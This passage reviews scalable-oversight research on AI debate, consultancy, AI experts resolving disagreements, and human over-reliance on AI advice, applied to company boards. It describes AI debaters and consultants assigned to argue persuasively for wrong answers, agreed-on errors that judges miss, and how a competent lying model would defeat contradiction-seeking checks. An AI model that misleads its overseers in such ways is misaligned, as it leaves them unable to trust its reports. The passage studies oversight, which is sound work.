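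Boards rarely have a correct version to compare with, but they can often ask for a test instead of another argument. At TSB, an assistant might have suggested simulating as many customers logging in at once as the bank expected on the first morning. Any director could easily have understood a failed test, though passing it would have proved much less, since the platform could still have failed in some other way.

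A test is also unreliable if the standard behind it is unclear or wrong. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried debates on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks. Judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the difference to unclear instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked them wrong. A board could have the same problem with a platform that passes every test if nobody has agreed what "ready" requires.

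### Experts who try to settle the dispute themselves

The experts could also narrow their disagreement together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI experts who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, each expert may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the discussion and gives an answer.

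The researchers tested this on difficult science and exam questions, not code, and both main judges were small AI models. They kept only questions that one expert got right and the other got wrong, so choosing between the two answers at random would be right half the time. The table shows the judges' average accuracy with each method and the accuracy of the better expert in each pair.

| Experts | Always trust the better expert | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
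|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 points on average, but debate did no better than chance here. With GPT-4o and Claude, reading two separate opinions worked better than either form of discussion. On average, a judge who trusted the better expert would have done best, but she would have needed to know which expert that was.

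The judges also seldom had a dispute to decide. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the experts persuading each other, and the experiment gives little evidence that a weak judge can check a crux once the experts have found it. GPT-4o and Claude settled on the wrong answer in roughly four out of ten disputes, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge almost never caught the error. When the researchers tried stronger judges with this pair, debate did slightly better.

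Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honestly looking for the truth. But a company's officer and its supplier may both want a project to go ahead, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that it should. The Australian practice of having opposing experts write a joint report carries a similar risk. A board that asks two experts to settle a dispute should also ask what they first disagreed about and what evidence changed someone's mind. An assistant could check whether that evidence exists and supports the change, which is a much smaller job than judging the whole project.

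## AI debaters and people who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the New York University debates gave each answer about a 50% chance at the start, because they knew nothing about the story. But overseers often already have an opinion. A director who has heard for a year that a project is going well will probably expect the next report to be sound, and she may dismiss a critic who is right.

Two studies tested whether a debate between AI models can correct people who begin with a mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, mainly covered COVID-19, about which many people had firm views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

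### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. From this group they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as whether pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness. All 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

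Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds in either a debate, where two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or a consultancy, where a single copy argued a side assigned at random. Judges could question the models between rounds. The models could cite reliable sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side, but judges saw only the citations, not the sources. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

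| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The figures in the study's abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones, are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end. The gap is large for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. The sceptics' gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and a test of whether the two groups responded differently was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). The final version of the study adds human judgments of climate change claims and puts debate's advantage over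 consultancy at 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

Before hearing any arguments, judges who were sceptical about COVID-19 were only slightly less accurate than mainstream judges, at about 61% compared with about 64%. Someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to be wrong about, for example, whether men produce more antibodies than women. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to AI arguments than of whether debate can overturn a false belief.

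The consultancy results show how hard people find it to resist a single AI expert. Rahman and colleagues report these results separately for consultants who were right and wrong, from which one can calculate that judges accepted 84% of the right answers but rejected only 37% of the wrong ones. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges changed their minds 61% of the time and sceptical judges 39%. Yet sceptics were nearly as willing to accept a correct consultant's correction (72%, compared with 78% for mainstream judges). In this small sample, sceptics seem to have been more sensitive to the quality of the AI's case, rather than just more suspicious of it.

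Debate also improved calibration, though not to a high standard. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they questioned a lone consultant. If their ratings are read as probabilities, judges in consultancy would have scored better by always saying 50%.

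### Debates about technologies few people follow

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had paid for research into supersonic passenger flights and then decided the flights were not viable.

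Each participant first said whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, which sorted people by whether their general belief was right. The participant then chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the participant questioned a single copy assigned to one of the statements.

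In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The increase was statistically significant even after adjusting for the number of tests (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate and consultancy groups started at different levels of accuracy, which matters because people who begin below 50% can improve by guessing. If everyone who read a debate had then tossed a coin, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. They finished with 53 right answers out of 92 (58%), and coin tosses would produce a result at least that far from half about 18% of the time. Their final score is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's 39 out of 80 (49%), since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

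The study's appendices contain the data for a better test. Two more groups read a debate and answered on their own before discussing it with others, so up to that discussion they had done the same thing as the main group. The table adds these two groups to the main one.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
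| Read a debate (main group) | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |
| All who read a debate | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 | 25 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |

The combined group started almost level with the consultancy group and gained ten points, which is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points in the main result. Guessing does not explain the gain well, because people who were guessing would have abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. People who read a debate changed 35% of their wrong answers and only 16% of their right ones. People who questioned a consultant changed 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones, so they changed many answers but were no more likely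 to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

This study had only 80 people in consultancy, so it can't establish on its own that debate is better. But Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all found that debate led by about ten points with human judges, which makes its advantage here more believable. Hearing two sides did not make people doubt everything, although hearing a second expert had that effect in some mock jury experiments. In the main group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

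About half of the judges had the wrong general belief. According to the appendix on procedure, this split was mostly natural rather than chosen to leave room for improvement. The researchers recruited people without regard to their beliefs and, where one group was larger, randomly removed some of its responses. However, they wrote the false statements to be tempting, so the starting accuracy reflects how hard they made the questions as well as how little people knew.

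### Why accuracy stayed so low

An overseer who is right 59% of the time is not much use, even if she was right only 48% of the time before. In the main group, people with the wrong general belief needed the most help, and they were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% for those with the right general belief.

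Human judges reached 88% accuracy in the debates by Khan and colleagues, where software checked each quotation against the story. Carro and colleagues gave their judges no comparable check. In their debate about supersonic flight, one debater wrote that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that a country cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. The instructions forbade looking anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe without checking either claim.

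A director could settle that dispute with a one-minute search, or an assistant could do it for her while she read. Debate combined with fact-checking would probably have done much better, though neither study tried it. The combination would probably fail when the disputed fact can't be looked up. Anyone can check whether an airliner such as Concorde flew, but there is often no public record of whether a supplier has finished its tests.

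In other respects, the task was easier than a board's. One of the two statements was always right, and the debater on the wrong side had to stay consistent with the false general belief. In this case, it had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A real officer defending a weak project can choose a much better position. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions had a simple structure, unlike the long chains of reasoning people would most need help with.

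They also acknowledge that no outside specialist checked the statements. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed judge could dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ, and would then be marked as holding the wrong belief. A few disputable items among 100 would not overturn the main result, but they could make people look slightly worse than they were.

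Judges' confidence helped somewhat to identify the more reliable answers. Of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, so even they were overconfident. They made up only 28% of the judges. Confidence had been a better guide in the debates by Khan and colleagues.

The researchers also had some people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same subject, to test whether correcting one belief would improve related judgments. For instance, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed might judge a statement about a crash in 2000 more accurately. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the plausible range for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no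 benefit.

### Three votes instead of one

Boards and juries decide as groups, and Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judgments. Weighted voting, which counts each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence, worked best. If one director is 95% confident that a report is misleading and two others are 40% confident that it is sound, the first outvotes the other two by 95 to 80.

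The researchers simulated these panels after the experiment by sorting 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and counting each group's votes. All three people in a group had read the same debate.

| Rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028), but they were calculated from the same people's answers as the earlier table, so they are not independent evidence for debate. After the debate, the difference between the two rules was two groups out of 72.

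Most of the improvement from voting follows from simple probability. If three people are each right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 59%, the overall accuracy of people who read a debate, the majority should be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what simple voting achieved. The same formula shows that voting lowers accuracy when people are usually wrong. If each of the three is right 44% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time.

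The results for groups followed much the same pattern. When most members started with the right general belief, the accuracy of weighted voting rose from 72% before the debate to 86% after it. When most started with the wrong one, it rose from 19% to 44%. A board whose members have all heard the same reassurances from the same officer may resemble the second kind of group, and weighting its votes more carefully would not help much. Including someone who has not been following the project would help more.

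Discussing the debates did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, two to four people who had read a debate discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence also rose.

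Mock jurors had gained much more from discussion in the experiment by Salerno and colleagues. But they had listened to a whole trial and could talk for up to half an hour, so one juror might well have remembered something important that the others had missed. Carro's participants had all just read the same text of 600 words or fewer, so they had little to tell each other. Discussion is more likely to help a board if its directors have read different parts of the evidence.

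A board would do well to have each director write down a provisional vote and a confidence rating before anyone speaks. The chair could then see whether the directors disagreed at the start, and whether the discussion brought out new evidence or only made people surer. Formally weighting votes by confidence is harder to recommend, because it barely beat a simple majority in this study and would give the most power on a real board to the most self-assured director.

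### AI models as judges

Both research teams also tested AI models as judges. If models judged debates better than laypeople, companies and AI developers could save much time by using them instead. The results seem to conflict. Rahman and colleagues found that some AI judges beat people, whereas Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but usually doesn't help weaker models.

The next table shows how often Carro's AI judges were right before and after reading the debates, when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

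| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People who read a debate | 48.5% | 58.6% |

People improved more than any model, but the five larger models were right far more often than people. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which got worse, was still 20 points more accurate than people at the end. The models' training data probably covered Concorde and black holes, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon a correct answer. For a question about public facts, an overseer would do better to ask a good model directly than to read a debate and decide for herself.

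GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 declined, but the evidence for both changes is weak. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 answers and changed 2 from right to wrong, which was barely statistically significant (p = .044). Claude corrected 5 and changed 17 from right to wrong, which was not significant after adjustment (p = .068), and it also did worse after consultancy. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that Claude may be too similar in ability to the debaters to gain from them. The other three large models hardly changed.

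The three small models favoured whichever argument came first. Without any assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side opened and 42% when the false side did. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude showed no clear order effect. Anyone who wants a model to judge two opposing reports can easily test for this problem by submitting them again in reverse order and checking whether the verdict changes.

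To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also assigned false beliefs to models. The results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective throughout, but later in the instructions said it could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may have found these instructions contradictory. A low score may therefore mean that the model kept playing its role, which would reveal little about how it would handle its own mistakes.

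Rahman and colleagues gave their AI judges more detailed personas, assigning each copy of GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 views of one of the human judges. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

It is unclear why giving the model a character helped, but it was not because the model had learned to judge like the person. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 66% of the time with a character and 68% without one. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. A company that used AI versions of its directors to predict their reactions to a proposal could easily be misled.

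The two studies got different results partly because they assigned the models different kinds of beliefs. In Carro's experiment, the assigned belief usually implied one of the two answers, so a model that stayed in character had to get the question wrong. In Rahman's, a general view about masks or vaccines seldom settled the question, so GPT-4o could stay in character and still use its knowledge of the virus.

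Neither study shows how well a model would judge a claim about something it had never read about, such as whether a particular bank's platform is ready. Tests with code and logic puzzles come closer, because a model can't just remember the answer, but their results were mixed. In tests where a critic examined a single answer, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in all five comparisons on Youden's J, a measure on which random guessing scores zero. The gains on macro-F1 were less consistent. When Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own answers, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The AI judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong, and they did as well or better when they saw the answers without the arguments.

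A board therefore has little reason yet to let a model make its decision, though it could reasonably ask one for a separate opinion. As with a critic, the board should first test the model on old reports, preferably ones that never became public, and compare the model's record with the directors'.

Adding more copies of the same model is unlikely to help. Carro and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they enlarged panels from three judges to seven. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges drawn from five models. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied characters, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of characters helped.

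Requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. A board could instead treat a panel's failure to agree as a sign that the claim needs more evidence.

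## Questioning a single AI adviser that is usually right

Most people who consult an AI ask one model a question, read the answer and perhaps ask a few more questions, rather than arranging a debate. The AI is then the expert, and as in open consultancy, nobody has instructed it to defend a wrong answer. Questioning it improves on the deference baseline only if the overseer can find its errors without rejecting too many right answers.

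### People who did better than the model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, reported that people could do this with a model that was often wrong. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and used one of its early chat assistants. They looked for questions that specialists could answer but that neither the model nor a layperson could reliably answer alone. Some were multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. The rest were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long for participants to read in the five minutes they had for each question.

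| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined answers of four people questioning it | 78% | 86% |
| Specialists or careful readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants who worked on the exam questions learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They often asked for definitions and individual facts before asking for help with the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also turned each possible answer into a true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions. If the model labeled two incompatible answers true, they knew not to rely on it. But the model sometimes agreed with a participant's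 misunderstanding.

For the stories, participants asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, then searched the text for it. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual word, such as "Jupiter", that they could look for. A director could check an AI summary of a board pack the same way.

Only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Leaving them out made sense for a study of people who need help, but it reduced each group to four. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would not have. This may have taught participants which tactics worked, although their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the task.

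Talking to the model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the four participants' combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, their answer was right only 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation for the exam results. A participant may have answered the questions she knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. She would then have done better than she or the model would have alone, without catching any errors.

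By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole gain. The exam questions had four possible answers, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, the same as the participants did alone. If she instead accepted the model's answer whenever she didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, she would score about 76%, close to the 75% that participants scored with the model. The model may do worse on questions that people find hard, so the close match is partly luck, but the strategy needs little skill at questioning.

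The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. According to a shorter version of the study, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer to an exam question and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. But people probably ask more about questions they find difficult, so longer conversations may reflect difficulty rather than cause mistakes.

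The story questions are better evidence that questioning can work. Participants could not have known the answers beforehand, and conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. They also had the text, so they could check the model's claims against it.

### When people know little and have nothing to check against

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it each question directly. Participants knew it was usually right, and the instructions recommended the tactics from Bowman's experiment.

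Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its original answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007).

The participants had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and in 72 of those 192 cases (38%) the person still answered correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be more than three times as likely to do better than always accepting the model's answer.

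The researchers read all 72 conversations to find out how people had overcome the model's error. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Another 12 successes had little to do with questioning: four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by asking an outside source. In the remaining 40, people drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. These 40 successes amount to about one in five of the model's original errors.

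Looking for contradictions helps only if the model contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that this tactic would probably fail against a competent liar or a model with a consistent but false belief. One judge in the New York University code pilots trusted a consultant because its account never changed.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. When the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The result agrees with earlier evidence that a written case for each side gives a judge much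 of the benefit of a debate.

People who read both arguments had worse calibration scores than those who did not, though their accuracy was similar. Those who did not were more confident in the model's answers, and their confidence was usually justified because the answers were usually right. An overseer can therefore get a good calibration score by deferring to a reliable adviser, and may be no better at noticing when the adviser is wrong.

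### Letting the AI suggest what to check

The second study tested one of the jobs an assistant could do for a director, which is to suggest questions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, on the same four subjects but with surgery in place of medicine. Participants worked through each question as follows:

1. They estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right.
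2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then gave a new estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate.

About half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4 in the second step, each marked as high, medium or low priority. One problem was to decide which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Its top suggestions were to look up those two words. Its last suggestion was to check for idioms that might affect the translation, which could have used up the 20 minutes without settling anything.

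People who received GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants each spent up to 16 hours on research, but on average they did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." But if a layperson is 75% confident in an answer and would find the contradiction in only one wrong answer out of ten, finding none should raise her confidence to about 77%. The increase should be even smaller if she understands the subject less, because she would miss more of the contradictions.

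Participants who got the suggestions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the other participants did, but moved less towards its right ones. This is the opposite of what an overseer needs from an assistant, although the effect was small. It came mainly from the first wave of 67 people, in which the suggestions lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. In the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each right answer and could stop researching once they reached a conclusion, the two groups did about equally well.

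Poor suggestions were probably part of the problem. The researchers asked specialists to assess the suggested questions that accompanied GPT-4's 12 wrong answers. Every set contained at least one question likely to lead a nonexpert towards the truth, but only 39% of all the questions, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to do so. Many would also have taken a long time to research.

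GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggested questions, so the study did not test an independent assistant. A model that wrongly treats a legal exception as applicable may suggest questions about the exception's details but none about whether it applies. A different model might have suggested that question, and a current model would probably write better questions than the 2023 version of GPT-4. A director can also question the officer and request the document behind his reply, whereas the study's participants had to find and interpret the evidence themselves. The study is a good reason not to let an AI choose the questions used to check its own answers, but it is much weaker evidence against AI-suggested questions in general.

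Ten other people did the same research without help from GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made good researchers less accurate. Still, a board that has one good researcher could reasonably ask her to look into a claim before she reads an AI's assessment of it.

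### How often people rely too much on AI

These results are typical of a much larger body of research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

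People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two example tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate on both.

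| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can recognise most birds will often notice when the AI names the wrong one, but most people wouldn't notice when it misjudges whether a review is fake. A nonexpert overseer usually has the same difficulty, at least on technical questions.

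Even experts can accept an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and how accountable people are for the result.

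Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments in Vaccaro's analysis understate how well people could do with AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each decision. Without such feedback, participants have little chance to discover when the AI tends to be wrong. When experiments explained the AI's answers but gave no feedback, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the plausible range included no gain.

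Berger and colleagues compared different experiments, none of which randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the difference may have another cause. Boards may also have to wait a year for feedback on whether a project was sound. They could instead practise on old projects, judging each report with the AI's help before learning how the project turned out.

### Remedies for over-reliance

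Cognitive forcing methods are meant to make people think harder before they accept an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these methods on 199 people. The methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

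Asking people to decide before they see the advice has produced some of the better results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation did better mainly when it was wrong. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation first did worse than trainees who had no AI. Choosing first seems to have helped them recognize bad advice without making them ignore good advice.

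*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a setup in which people first made their own judgment and saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed with them. When it did, they kept their own judgment 84% of the time if they were right, but only 41% of the time if the AI was right. They could evidently tell good corrections from bad ones, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who received the advice in the usual way.

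Most people can form some opinion about two faces, but a director may have no idea whether a banking platform is ready, so writing down a guess would be of little use to her. She could instead write down what evidence would persuade her, such as a successful test with a full day's customers, and then check whether the AI's assessment mentions any of it.

Warnings have worked less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person randomised trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but people generally became no better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and some became more confident after deciding badly. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists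 were more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions when the AI showed how uncertain it was, even though it had advised accepting them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 62% of cases with the simplest design and 67% with the most detailed one, while someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%. The designs changed only how often people followed the AI, not how well they told good advice from bad.

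Giving people something to check seems to work better than telling them to be careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing sources made people rely more on a model's right answers and less on its wrong ones. People also did well in the experiments with stories once they could compare a quotation with the text.

### How many checks are enough

An overseer who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to check small parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a series of small checks would justify accepting an AI's claim. They borrowed the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The person chooses a check, the AI supplies its details, and the person carries it out. The person rejects the claim if any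 check fails and accepts it only after a certain number of passes.

The calculation uses *q*, the greatest chance that a false claim will pass a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c*, the chance that she carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she carries out incorrectly, so its chance of passing one check is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *q* is one half and she never makes a mistake, a false claim passes five checks at most 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%.

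True claims can also fail checks, because the AI may reply poorly or the person may make a mistake. The next table assumes that *q* is one half, the AI replies adequately to 99% of checks on a true claim, and the person carries out 99% of checks correctly.

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
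| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

More checks therefore catch more false claims but also cause more false alarms. A tired overseer would do worse than the table indicates, because she would make more mistakes in the later rounds.

The calculation assumes that each new check has the same chance of exposing a false claim that has passed all the earlier ones. Checks that share an error do not meet this condition. Suppose half of all false claims come from a mistaken belief that every check relies on, and a single check exposes the other half. A false claim is then as likely to pass five checks as one, so the last four add nothing. Even if only one false claim in ten is of a kind that no check can expose, about 12% will survive five checks, instead of 3%.

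Asking one AI the same question in five ways can easily go wrong, because all five replies may depend on the same false belief. Recchia's participants had a similar problem when GPT-4 suggested how to check its own answers. A director would learn more from five checks that use different evidence, such as a test log, a supplier's letter and complaints from an earlier migration.

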